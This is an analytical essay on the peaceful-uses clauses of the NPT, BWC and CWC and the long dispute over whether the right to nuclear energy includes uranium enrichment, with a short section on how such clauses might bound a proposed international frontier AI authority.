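# Peaceful-uses guarantees in weapons treaties, and whether a similar clause could limit an AI authority

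## What do peaceful-uses clauses promise, and why do weapons treaties contain them?

A peaceful-uses clause protects civilian use of a technology that the same treaty controls. Each of the three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction has one: Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Governments that accepted limits on a weapon used these articles to put in writing that the limits would not deprive them of the civilian industry based on the same science. They have since invoked the articles against inspectors, export controls and sanctions. The clauses are also relevant to artificial intelligence, because several proposals would create an international body to restrict the most capable AI systems, and anyone who builds or uses ordinary ones has reason to ask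 where that body's powers would stop.

### One technology, two uses

Nuclear, biological and chemical technologies are all dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. A power reactor produces plutonium, and a state that separates it from the spent fuel has the explosive material for a bomb. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister whose UN resolutions eventually led to the NPT, warned about this in 1959. According to *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), lecture notes on the treaty's history, he said that states without nuclear weapons were already building such reactors, and that their governments would find it harder and harder to resist pressure at home to go further. A fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow the same bacteria for a weapon. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army released it against Allied troops at Ypres in 1915.

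Negotiators banned the weapons but left the technology in civilian hands, because few industrial states would have signed a ban on reactors, fermenters or chlorine. This made the line between weapons and civilian technology the central issue.

Governments signed the NPT on 1 July 1968 and extended it indefinitely in May 1995, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states and agree not to pass weapons on. All other parties agree not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency was founded in 1957, before the treaty, to promote nuclear energy as well as to police it. *Governing dual-use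 technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. The agency cannot impose penalties itself. As the paper describes, its inspectors report to a 35-state Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

Governments next signed the BWC, in April 1972, and *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* dates its entry into force to 26 March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has no inspectorate. Its parties exchange information voluntarily, consult one another when they suspect a violation, and meet at periodic review conferences to assess the treaty, normally deciding by consensus. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under this arrangement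 until defectors exposed it.

The CWC took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its negotiators modelled its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), on the IAEA. They went further by letting any party that doubts another's compliance request a surprise "challenge inspection". According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the other party has no right to refuse.

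Supplier groups are informal associations of exporting states that coordinate export controls outside all three treaties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group chemical and biological ones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement conventional arms and other dual-use goods. Members agree on lists and guidelines, then apply them through their own licensing laws. A supplier group is not a party to the NPT or the CWC, so it cannot break a promise in either, but a member that has joined the treaty can.

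### What governments wanted in return

Aiken did not think that states without nuclear weapons deserved anything for staying that way, because the spread of the bomb endangered them as much as anyone and a ban would itself benefit them. But in 1961 Sweden proposed asking such states under what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons, which implied that they might reasonably set some. Sixty-two governments replied in 1962. Most wanted their neighbours to make the same renunciation, and a few, including Italy, wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. *International Nuclear Controls* treats this as the turning point in the negotiations, with negotiators acting from the mid-1960s as if states had a right to the bomb and the only open question was what they should receive for giving it up.

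States without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them partly in return for access to civilian nuclear energy. Shaker (1980), who was a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, reports in the three-volume history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that no one disputed the general idea that the treaty should not hamper access to peaceful technology. Rich states cared about this as much as poor ones. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told the Bundestag in April 1967 that his country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on it.

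German scientists were developing fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn, and German industry feared that foreign inspectors would take the secrets home. Japan had the same fear. Brandt therefore asked for controls that would not interfere with factory operations, would check material only at the end points of production, and would perhaps rely on automatic instruments. The drafters partly accommodated him. The NPT's preamble supports safeguards on the flow of material at "certain strategic points", and Article III requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic and technological development.

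States with no nuclear industry wanted help building one. The identical American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 offered only a right to take part in the exchange of information. Nigeria objected that this right was worth little if the states that held the knowledge had no duty to share it, and proposed that parties "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. Italy, which had little coal or oil and remembered its trouble getting German coal during the war, wanted the clause to cover equipment and nuclear material as well. The United States at first saw no need for either change, but accepted both in May 1968, in the last weeks of the negotiation. Its representative told the General Assembly that sharing was now both a right of the non-nuclear powers and "a commitment to action" by those able to contribute.

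Two attempts to extend the promise failed, which shows where the drafters thought it ended. Brazil tried twice to have the peaceful right cover nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. No one could tell such a device from a bomb, so the treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. Article V instead offers them the benefits of other states' explosions. Spain and Mexico wanted the treaty to require nuclear states to supply nuclear energy aid, but an overwhelming majority of UN members rejected this, according to *International Nuclear Controls*.

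The biological and chemical weapons treaties inherited much of this language. Soviet-bloc states put a version of the NPT text into a BWC draft in 1971, non-aligned states added to it, and hardly anyone objected. Governments that had never considered a biological weapon gave up nothing by renouncing one, and the clause gave them a reason to join. By the time of the CWC, the parties had a large existing industry in mind, and the preamble states their desire "to promote free trade in chemicals".

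### Is the NPT a bargain of equal parts?

Diplomats commonly describe the NPT as resting on three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. Daniel Joyner, a law professor, made a legal argument for this view in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He pointed out that the early drafts, written by the nuclear-weapon states, dealt only with non-proliferation. Peaceful use and disarmament were added when other states joined the talks, and there would have been no treaty without those provisions. Joyner concluded that the NPT is a contract in which each side made concessions in return for something it wanted, that its three purposes carry equal weight, and that nuclear-weapon states had acted illegally when they read Article IV as subordinate to non-proliferation.

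Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the 2000 review conference, rejected the argument in his Arms Control Today article *Misinterpreting the NPT*. He accepted the drafting history but denied that it amounted to a contract. In his view, states without nuclear weapons served their own interests by renouncing them, since each gained the assurance that its neighbours had renounced them too. He recalled a West African official who favoured a permanent treaty in 1995 because, although his country was not then worried about its neighbours, he could not be sure that would still be true in 25 years. Wulf also noted that Articles I and II flatly forbid transfer and acquisition, whereas under Article IV parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible" exchange, and the right to peaceful use holds only "in conformity with" Articles I and II.

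The comparison of wording is Wulf's best evidence. He also cites the treaty's title, which is weaker support. Finally, he recalls that the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of mostly developing states that most often invokes peaceful-uses clauses, resisted giving peaceful uses equal time before the 2000 conference because it cared more about disarmament. That is evidence about diplomacy in 2000, but little evidence of what states agreed in 1968. Wulf had also run the American policy on the treaty that Joyner was attacking.

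*International Nuclear Controls* reads the treaty as combining two conflicting ideas. On this reading, Articles I to III come from Aiken's fear that any new nuclear state makes war more likely. Articles IV to VI and the right to withdraw come from the later view that the superpowers' arsenals were the greater danger and that other states should be compensated for forgoing nuclear weapons. If that is right, the drafting record cannot supply a single purpose by which to interpret the rest of the treaty. The record does support Joyner's claim that Article IV helped make the treaty acceptable, but this does not show that the drafters gave the article equal legal force. The rejection of a duty to supply suggests that they took care not to.

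### Five kinds of clause

The term "peaceful-uses clause" covers several different promises, and treating them as one causes much confused argument. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has the longest set, split between Article VI (*Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*) and Article XI (*Economic and Technological Development*), both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Kind of clause | Where it appears | Whom it binds | What would breach it | Who could rule on a breach |
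|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | NPT IV.1 (CWC VI.1 and XI.2(a) are close relatives) | All parties, whenever they interpret the treaty | Reading the treaty as a ban on peaceful work that its prohibitions leave alone | No tribunal; parties debate it at review conferences |
| Non-hampering clause | NPT III.3; BWC X.2; CWC VI.11 and XI.1, with VI.10 on intrusion | Those who carry out controls: the IAEA and its host states, all BWC parties, the OPCW and all CWC parties | Controls that burden civilian work more than the treaty's purpose needs | NPT and BWC: review conferences; CWC: the OPCW's member states |
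| Cooperation duty | NPT IV.2; BWC X.1; CWC XI.2(b) | All parties, in practice those with something to share | A general refusal to share with parties that comply | As for the non-hampering clause |
| Trade-restriction rule | CWC XI.2(c) | CWC parties in their dealings with each other, chiefly exporters | Keeping a restriction on peaceful chemical trade that clashes with the convention's obligations | The OPCW's member states, or the International Court of Justice if both sides consent |
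| No-further-measures rule | CWC XI.2(d) | All CWC parties | Citing the convention as grounds for a measure it neither provides for nor permits | As for the trade-restriction rule |

A savings clause keeps a treaty from affecting an existing right. The one in NPT Article IV.1 protects the "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The drafters treated this as a right states already had, and Shaker quotes a delegate who called it inherent in sovereignty. The drafters attached two conditions, non-discrimination and conformity with Articles I and II, but did not define "peaceful", which has led to a long dispute over whether the right includes enriching uranium. Under CWC Article VI.1, by contrast, each party has the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes "subject to the provisions of this Convention", so the convention's rules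 limit the right. BWC Article X contains no savings clause.

A non-hampering clause requires the parties to carry out a treaty in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. NPT Article III.3 applies this requirement only to safeguards, while the BWC and the CWC apply it to the whole treaty. The NPT and the BWC require implementation in a manner "designed to" avoid hampering, whereas the CWC requires a manner "which avoids" it. On a literal reading, a carefully planned inspection that still shut down a production line for a week would comply with the NPT's clause but violate the CWC's. However, none of the treaties defines hampering, and every inspection places some burden on its host. If the clause prohibited every such burden, it would prohibit the inspections that the same treaties require. It can therefore prohibit only excessive burdens, and someone has to judge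 which burdens are excessive.

The clauses also differ in whom they address. The IAEA is not a party to the NPT, which only states can join, so Article III.3 applies to it through the safeguards agreements that each state concludes with it. CWC Article VI.10 is the only clause in the table that puts a duty on an inspectorate by name. It requires the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, to avoid "undue intrusion" into permitted chemical activities and to follow a separate annex on confidential information. NPT Article III.1, which is not usually listed as a peaceful-uses clause, also limits inspectors. Under it, states accept safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they keep their obligations under the treaty. This limits the purpose of the inspectors' work, while Article III.3 governs how they carry it out.

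In a cooperation duty, parties promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The core sentence is almost the same in the NPT, the BWC and the CWC. The NPT and the BWC add that parties "in a position to do so" shall also cooperate in developing peaceful applications. The NPT mentions the needs of developing areas here, and the BWC mentions disease prevention. Article XI of the CWC does not include this addition. Because the duty falls on the parties in general, it is hard to say which of them has broken it. A single refusal to sell a reactor would hardly prove a breach, since the buyer can try other suppliers.

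The trade-restriction rule and the no-further-measures rule appear only in the CWC. Under Article XI.2(c), parties promise not to keep restrictions among themselves, including those in "any international agreements", that impede peaceful chemical trade and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". How much this prohibits depends on what counts as "incompatible". A restriction that helps a state carry out its duty not to assist a weapons programme is arguably compatible, but whether export licences are compatible remains contested. Under Article XI.2(e), parties also undertake to review their existing national rules on chemical trade and bring them into line with the convention.

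Article XI.2(d), the no-further-measures rule, comes closest to a limit on mandate. It bars parties from using the convention as grounds for any measures other than those "provided for, or permitted, under this Convention". The text leaves two gaps. First, a government that wants to restrict a rival's chemical trade can cite national security or foreign policy instead of the convention. Second, the rule is addressed to states parties, so it restrains the OPCW only to the extent that states consider themselves bound by it when they vote in the organisation's governing bodies.

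The treaties offer least on the last column of the table. None gives a court power to hear a complaint about these clauses unless both sides agree. The NPT has no article on settling disputes. A review conference can discuss an alleged breach, but it acts by consensus, which includes the accused state, and Wulf holds that even an agreed final document is a political commitment without the force of law. Joyner thought such documents could count as agreements on what the treaty means. Under the BWC, a state can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a finding. The CWC has the most institutions and procedures, with a conference of all parties, an elected Executive Council of 41 members, and an article on disputes that lets two states go to the International Court of Justice by mutual agreement.

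In the nuclear case, the IAEA's board can take up concerns that a state's programme has stopped being peaceful, and the Security Council can impose sanctions. But the NPT gives no comparable body the job of deciding whether controls have begun to hamper a peaceful programme.

### How the CWC sorts lawful from unlawful chemicals

Before any of the CWC's clauses comes into play, the convention protects civilian users through its definition of a weapon. Lawyers call the device the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, in the text of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities match those purposes. Toxic chemicals are all those whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted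 purposes come in four groups:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The test therefore covers both purpose and quantity. Chlorine at a waterworks passes on both counts, since it is there to treat water and the amount suits the number of customers. If an army fills shells with the same chlorine, its intention makes the chlorine a weapon. If a small research laboratory holds hundreds of tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient, it fails on quantity, even if the director says the chemical is for research. The schedules, which are the lists of chemicals in the convention's annex, identify substances for inspectors to monitor routinely, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. Chlorine is on none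 of the schedules, yet using it as a weapon violates the convention.

This arrangement has held up well because it covers newly invented poisons without an amendment. It also makes inspection difficult, since inspectors can measure how much of a chemical someone has but must infer what it is for. The burden falls on the user, because a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has an acceptable purpose and a plausible amount. The BWC's Article I applies a similar test to germs and toxins. The NPT instead bans nuclear explosive devices themselves, whatever their intended use, which is why Brazil's canal-digging explosives could not be exempted.

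### Liberties and claims

Legal theorists distinguish two meanings of "a right". A liberty is the absence of a prohibition, so a state has a liberty under a treaty to run a reactor if the treaty does not forbid it. A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to satisfy, so a state has a claim to a reactor if someone must supply one. A liberty does not imply a claim. For example, a driving licence gives its holder a liberty to drive but no claim to a car.

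The savings clause in NPT Article IV.1 states a liberty. A state that complies with Articles I and II and wants to build a research reactor can cite the clause if another government alleges that the treaty prohibits the reactor, but not if a manufacturer refuses to sell. The rights in CWC Articles VI.1 and XI.2(a) are also liberties, even though XI.2(a) includes a right to "acquire" chemicals. Non-hampering clauses create modest claims, which a treaty body or another party satisfies by not interfering.

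Cooperation duties can be read as giving states a right to be supplied, and the Non-Aligned Movement has often read them that way. The American statement of May 1968, with its "commitment to action", gives that reading some support, but other evidence from the period points against it. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that "fullest possible" meant cooperation only to the extent that a party was in a position to provide it, and that reciprocity might be a factor. Delegates from allied countries stressed that they meant genuine cooperation, not unlimited gifts. Later practice also counts against it. Wulf notes that all nuclear suppliers attach conditions to their exports, that the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in 1992 to require safeguards on a buyer's entire nuclear programme, and that the NPT's parties knew this when they made the treaty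 permanent three years later.

Article IV creates a real duty to share, but it does not specify which state owes which item to whom, or when. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's CWC authority (NACWC), lists "encouraging activities relating to peaceful uses of chemistry" among that convention's positive obligations, and encouragement is a fair description of what a party can expect. A government that reads Article IV as a supply contract will see every refusal as a breach, while its suppliers can believe in good faith that they have complied.

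### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier AI authority would be an international body with power to restrict development of the most capable AI systems. None exists, but Wasil and colleagues list forms that scholars have proposed, including a joint international project to develop certain kinds of advanced AI, and institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised development or certify national regulators. Such a body's powers could be limited by a training-compute threshold, which is set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ordinary AI use would fall outside those powers. It includes building, running or adapting systems less capable than those the authority would control, such as a hospital's scan-reading software or a bank's fraud detector.

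Permitted and prohibited AI work would use the same equipment, much as power reactors and bomb programmes do. The chips and data centres that train a frontier model also run everyday services, so inspectors looking for secret training would have to enter buildings where companies do lawful commercial work. AI companies would probably raise Brandt's objection about production secrets. Wasil and colleagues mention that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the BWC because it was concerned about proprietary information.

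The line between regulated and unregulated work could also move. If developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, an authority will miss dangerous systems unless it lowers its computation threshold, and lowering it will bring in work that the authority was never meant to govern. Wasil and colleagues say an AI agreement would need to be able to adapt to technological change. A government with an AI industry to protect might agree but still want a written limit on how far the authority could adapt without asking its members again.

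## Does the right to peaceful nuclear energy include enriching uranium?

A savings clause is easy to apply when the activity it protects is harmless. No government disputes that NPT Article IV.1 covers a hospital's radiotherapy unit. The clause is harder to apply to uranium enrichment, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. Governments and lawyers have argued since the 1960s over whether the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment.

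In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and most of the work comes at the start. By the time the share reaches 4 per cent, or one atom in 25, the plant has removed about 115 of the 139 unwanted atoms that came with each useful one. By the standard formula for separation work, the plant has then done about two-thirds of the work needed for 90 per cent, assuming that the waste still holds 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

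*Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010) brought together several American critics of a broad right to nuclear technology. One of them, Christopher Ford, who had spoken for the United States at the treaty's 2005 review conference, points out that the basic physics of the bomb has long been public. The greatest technical barrier, he writes, has been getting enough fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A state that can enrich uranium has passed that barrier.

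### The words of Article IV

Article IV.1 is a savings clause, so the "inalienable right" it mentions, which diplomats often quote as though it settled the matter, is only a right that states already had. Goodman (2026) notes in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the clause does not enlarge this right. If Article II forbids enrichment, Article IV.1 cannot permit it, and if Article II does not forbid it, a state could enrich even without Article IV.1. The clause adds only a rule that no one may interpret the other articles so broadly that they restrict peaceful work.

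The treaty doesn't define "peaceful purposes", and a centrifuge plant looks much the same whether its owner wants reactor fuel or a bomb, so the test has to be what the owner intends. Two states with identical plants can therefore be in different legal positions. Outsiders can infer a state's intent only from circumstances, such as whether it hid the plant and whether it has reactors to fuel.

"Without discrimination" attracted little debate. According to Shaker, Romania suggested adding "on a basis of equality" in October 1967 and dropped the idea after Canada replied that the two phrases meant the same thing. The phrase became more important later, when President George W. Bush proposed in February 2004 that suppliers refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. The treaty may well allow such a policy on exports, but a rule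 that gave only states with existing plants the right to enrich would be hard to reconcile with "without discrimination". Japan would have the right and Jordan would not, merely because Japan had started earlier. A condition that applied equally to every state, such as compliance with safeguards, would avoid this problem.

The answer depends mostly on the last phrase, "in conformity with Articles I and II". Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Whether enrichment conforms to this depends on what counts as the start of manufacture.

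The phrase does not mention Article III, which requires safeguards. But the 2000 review conference adopted by consensus a final document that described the right as one to be exercised in conformity with Articles I, II and III. Robert Zarate, another contributor to Sokolski's volume, found that the final document of the Non-Aligned Movement's 2006 summit listed the same three articles. So the states most protective of the right have accepted, at least as a political commitment, that it also depends on safeguards.

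### Where manufacture begins

The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing by name. The delegates who negotiated it in Geneva knew they had to draw a line somewhere. In February 1966, Alva Myrdal of Sweden told them that a state climbs towards a bomb on a long ladder with many rungs, and asked at which rung the treaty should stop it. She thought banning the final act of manufacture would come too late and banning early laboratory research would be too intrusive, so she wanted something in between.

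A month later the Burmese delegate suggested drawing the line at the production of fissile material. He said this was the first essential step in manufacturing weapons, so a promise not to manufacture them would in effect mean giving it up. Britain's Sir Michael Wright had told the same committee in 1962 that fissile material was the one thing found in nuclear warheads and in no other weapon.

Zarate quotes all three speeches as evidence that delegates regarded fuel-making as close to weapon-making. They plainly did, but none of the speeches was a draft article, and Wright spoke three years before the first draft of the treaty. The final text is also narrower than the Soviet draft of September 1965, which would have banned "preparation for manufacture" as well as manufacture. Someone could have argued that an enrichment plant was preparation, but the final text bans only manufacture. The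 rules on assistance also leave out preparation, and Shaker concludes from this that states without nuclear weapons may seek help with activities that fall short of manufacture.

Switzerland wanted the point in writing, so in November 1967 it sent the American and Soviet co-chairmen a note. The note gave its understanding that the ban did not cover enriching uranium, extracting plutonium from spent fuel or making heavy water, as long as the purpose was civilian. The Swiss added that the two governments could confirm this, since they had written the text.

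Other delegations tried to write fuel-making into Article IV. Spain proposed that the article refer to "the entire technology of reactors and fuels", but the committee rejected the amendment. According to Goodman, several countries proposed explicit rights to fuel-cycle technology, and none succeeded. In August 1967, Italian foreign minister Amintore Fanfani suggested that the nuclear powers transfer set amounts of fissile material to other states. The committee praised his idea but never seriously examined it.

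Eldon Greenberg, a lawyer whose essay also appears in Sokolski's volume, cites the Spanish and Mexican defeats as evidence that the drafters did not want to oblige anyone to supply every form of nuclear technology. That is a fair inference about supply, but the defeats are little evidence of what a state may build for itself, because a committee can decline to promise a technology without prohibiting it.

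The General Assembly resolution that commended the finished treaty to governments in June 1968 also favours a broad right. In a paragraph added partly to reassure Italy, the Assembly declared itself convinced that signatories would be able to acquire "source and special fissionable materials" and equipment for the "processing, use and production" of nuclear material. Special fissionable materials include enriched uranium and plutonium. Greenberg replies that the paragraph guarantees nothing and only records an expectation, which rested on a forecast of a plutonium-fuelled economy that never came about. He is right that it guarantees nothing, but governments would hardly have expected all signatories to acquire equipment for an activity they believed they were banning.

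### What the Senate heard in 1968

The clearest statement on enrichment comes from the American ratification hearings. Senator Case asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk how the treaty distinguished an explosive device from permitted research. Rusk and William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, first answered that the treaty prohibited work leading to an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. Foster then submitted a longer written reply, which repeated what American negotiators had told other delegations during the talks.

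Foster explained that the United States did not think it possible to write a complete definition of "manufacture", because too many situations might arise. Instead, he gave examples. Building a prototype bomb would count as manufacture, and so would making components useful only in a bomb. Evidence that an activity was aimed at acquiring an explosive device would tend to show a violation. Enrichment and the stockpiling of fissile material "in connection with a peaceful program" would not be violations, so long as both were under safeguards. He said the treaty would also allow fast breeder reactors and research on metallic plutonium, a material that bomb-makers use. But he warned that placing an activity under safeguards "would not, in and of itself," settle whether it complied with the treaty.

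A government's assurance to its own legislature does not normally bind other governments, but this one carries more weight than most because other delegations had already heard the same position in Geneva. Goodman calls American statements on the subject authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiating committee, drafted the text together and agreed on how to answer other countries' amendments.

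Greenberg instead emphasizes that Foster said only that enrichment would not be a violation *per se*, so a particular plant could still be one. This is correct, and it is a useful check on governments that quote the permission without the warning. But under Foster's account, a safeguarded enrichment plant is still lawful unless the facts show that its owner wants a bomb.

### A full right to the fuel cycle

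Russia takes the broadest view. At the 2026 review conference, Kondratenkov said that the treaty does not restrict developing the fuel cycle, or the quantity, composition or enrichment level of the material a party may hold (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He said it requires only that states keep the material under safeguards and do not divert it to weapons. Iran's UN mission made the same argument on 2 May 2026, claiming that no legal restriction applies to the level of enrichment under IAEA supervision (Gokmen 2026, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). Joyner's argument that peaceful use ranks equally with non-proliferation also supports this view, since it removes any reason to read Article IV narrowly.

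The Russian statement describes the treaty's text accurately. No article sets a maximum enrichment level, so a state that enriches to 60 per cent under safeguards has broken no numerical rule. But the level can be evidence of purpose. A state that enriches far beyond what its reactors use has to explain why, and under Foster's answer, other governments may draw conclusions if it cannot.

The argument is weaker when its supporters use it to condemn what other states do. Kondratenkov also said that "any restrictive measures" damage the treaty. According to Ford, Iran has gone further. In 2008 it called suppliers' restrictions clear violations of Article IV. In 2009 it claimed a right to compensation for them and argued that allegations of non-compliance should not limit any state's rights. None of these claims follows from the absence of a ban on enrichment. A state can be free to build centrifuges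 without being entitled to buy them, and the wording agreed in 2000 makes compliance with safeguards a condition of the right.

### A liberty without a claim to supply

Goodman, who retired from the State Department in 2025 after 30 years of work on nuclear policy, takes a position between those of Russia and the American critics. In his view, the treaty gives no explicit right to any particular technology but "generally permits" enrichment and reprocessing that do not serve weapons production. Safeguards create a presumption that an activity is peaceful. A state that diverts material or works in secret loses that presumption. Iran lost it after the IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had undeclared nuclear activities.

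Goodman reports that while the treaty was still being negotiated, American negotiators told other delegations that the promise to "facilitate" exchange would not override existing laws on exports or intellectual property. A supplier may therefore refuse to help a state enrich uranium, even though the state is allowed to do so.

Goodman's reading fits the text and the record of 1968 better than the others do. It also comes from a man whose former employer had good reason to want a narrower right. In practice, however, it would let a state comply with every rule while it builds plants and accumulates material, then leave the treaty under Article X with three months' notice. North Korea showed that a state might actually withdraw. Under this reading, other governments have no legal ground to object until the state breaks a rule or its intentions become visible, and by then the state may need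 very little time to finish a weapon.

### A right that depends on effective safeguards

Ford and Zarate try to close this gap. Ford argues that the treaty strongly commits its parties to sharing the benefits of nuclear energy, but not to sharing, or even allowing, any specific technology. Whether a state may have an enrichment plant would then be a case-by-case policy question. The answer would depend mainly on "safeguardability", his term for whether inspectors could detect misuse early enough for other governments to respond.

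Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a state is diverting uranium from an enrichment plant. They can count fuel rods, but in an enrichment plant they have to measure gas, and every measurement has some error. In a large plant, a small percentage error can amount to enough material for a bomb. Sokolski claimed in 2010 that the IAEA routinely lost count of many bombs' worth of material each year at declared fuel-making sites. Even an accurate measurement may come too late if the state can turn diverted uranium into a weapon within days or weeks.

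Zarate turns the idea into three conditions for fuel-making to fall within the right: it must be economically beneficial, it must carry a low risk of proliferation, and the state must comply fully with effective safeguards. He derives the first condition from the preamble, which promises all parties the "benefits" of peaceful nuclear technology. Foster introduced Article IV in 1967 as an elaboration of that principle.

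Zarate's best argument is an analogy with peaceful nuclear explosions, where Article V offers non-nuclear states the benefits without the device. He suggests that other states could likewise supply reactor fuel while keeping the enrichment plants. The analogy shows that the drafters could separate a benefit from the technology behind it. It also shows that they used express words when they wanted to deny a civilian technology outright. They banned "other nuclear explosive devices" in Article II and provided compensation in Article V. They did neither for enrichment, although Myrdal and the Swiss government had raised it directly with them.

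Of the three conditions, compliance has the most support, from the 2000 final document and from Foster's insistence on safeguards. The requirement that safeguards give early warning has much less. Article III obliges a state to accept safeguards but sets no minimum warning time. Greenberg answers that senators approved the treaty on the assumption that inspectors would improve. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee admitted that it had received "no completely satisfactory answer" about how effective safeguards would be, and it recommended ratification anyway, without making the right depend on better safeguards.

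Economic benefit has the least support as a separate legal test. Governments subsidise many peaceful activities that lose money, and no one considers a research reactor military because it is unprofitable. Cost can still be evidence of purpose. If a state with no reactors to fuel pays for a large enrichment plant when it could buy fuel more cheaply, other governments may reasonably suspect that it wants something besides fuel. Foster's answer already allows that inference without a new condition.

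Ford accepts that both his interpretation and the technology-rights interpretation may be "legally available", but argues that his is better because it does not put Article IV in conflict with the rest of the treaty.

### No right to make fuel

On the narrowest reading, Article IV does not protect fuel-making at all. Greenberg's position is more cautious, though writers often attribute this reading to him. He denies that the treaty contains fixed rules about any technology. He would presume that an activity is for weapons, and therefore violates Articles I and II, when the risk is great, the economic case is poor and the safeguards are ineffective. He applies this presumption to reprocessing and plutonium fuel, concluding that states without nuclear weapons should "generally" not have them, but he makes no equivalent finding about enrichment. To extend his argument to enrichment, one would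 have to show that the same three conditions hold and explain away Foster's direct statement that safeguarded enrichment is permitted.

Sokolski goes further and asks whether an activity can count as "peaceful" if it is so close to bomb-making that no inspector can reliably detect a diversion in time. He thinks protected activities should be measurably beneficial and far enough from a bomb for inspectors to give warning, and he doubts that fuel-making meets either test. Albert Wohlstetter, the American nuclear strategist, made a similar case in 1979, arguing that no reasonable reading of the treaty would give states a right to material that could be used in a bomb within days or hours.

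These are good reasons to want a narrower treaty, but as an interpretation of the existing one, the argument conflicts with what the parties have done since 1970. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil, none of which has nuclear weapons, have made nuclear fuel under safeguards. Sokolski himself lists all four, along with the United States, among the governments that accept a broad right. Lawyers give weight to how the parties apply a treaty, so an interpretation that implies several of them have been in breach for decades needs very strong support from the text, and this one has little.

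Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni defend a milder version of the claim, which is easier to support, in their 2025 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. Goodman cites the article and accepts its point that the treaty establishes no explicit right to any specific technology. But the treaty can leave states free to carry out an activity without guaranteeing a right to it, and much of the public quarrel over the "right to enrich" comes from assuming that both can't be true.

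### Why the dispute has lasted

The American position has not been consistent. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said in 2004 that the treaty "provides no right to such sensitive fuel cycle technologies". A year later the United States argued in a working paper that the treaty neither guarantees nor prohibits any particular fuel-cycle facility. In 2007 the Department of Energy wrote that all signatories "retain the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes". The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this a mistake and asked for clarification. Ford recounts that the State Department took four months to reply and did not answer the question.

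Part of the reason was tactical. After 2004 the United States hoped to persuade states to give up making nuclear fuel in return for a reliable supply, and officials thought that arguing about rights would offend the governments they needed to persuade. Many states, American allies and adversaries alike, refused anyway. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina were all unwilling to renounce what they regarded as a right. Sokolski told Congress in 2006 that, to his knowledge, Ford had tried to get approval for a stronger statement at the 2005 conference. Ford was allowed to say that the United States had no duty to supply enrichment technology but, according to Sokolski, not that states had no right to develop it themselves.

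Statements made in 2026 did not settle the issue. On 4 May, the European Union (2026) reaffirmed its support for the inalienable right of all parties. The next day, Shen (2026), in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, described peaceful use as an inalienable right of states parties. Both statements are compatible with every reading from Russia's to Zarate's, because the disagreement is over what the right covers.

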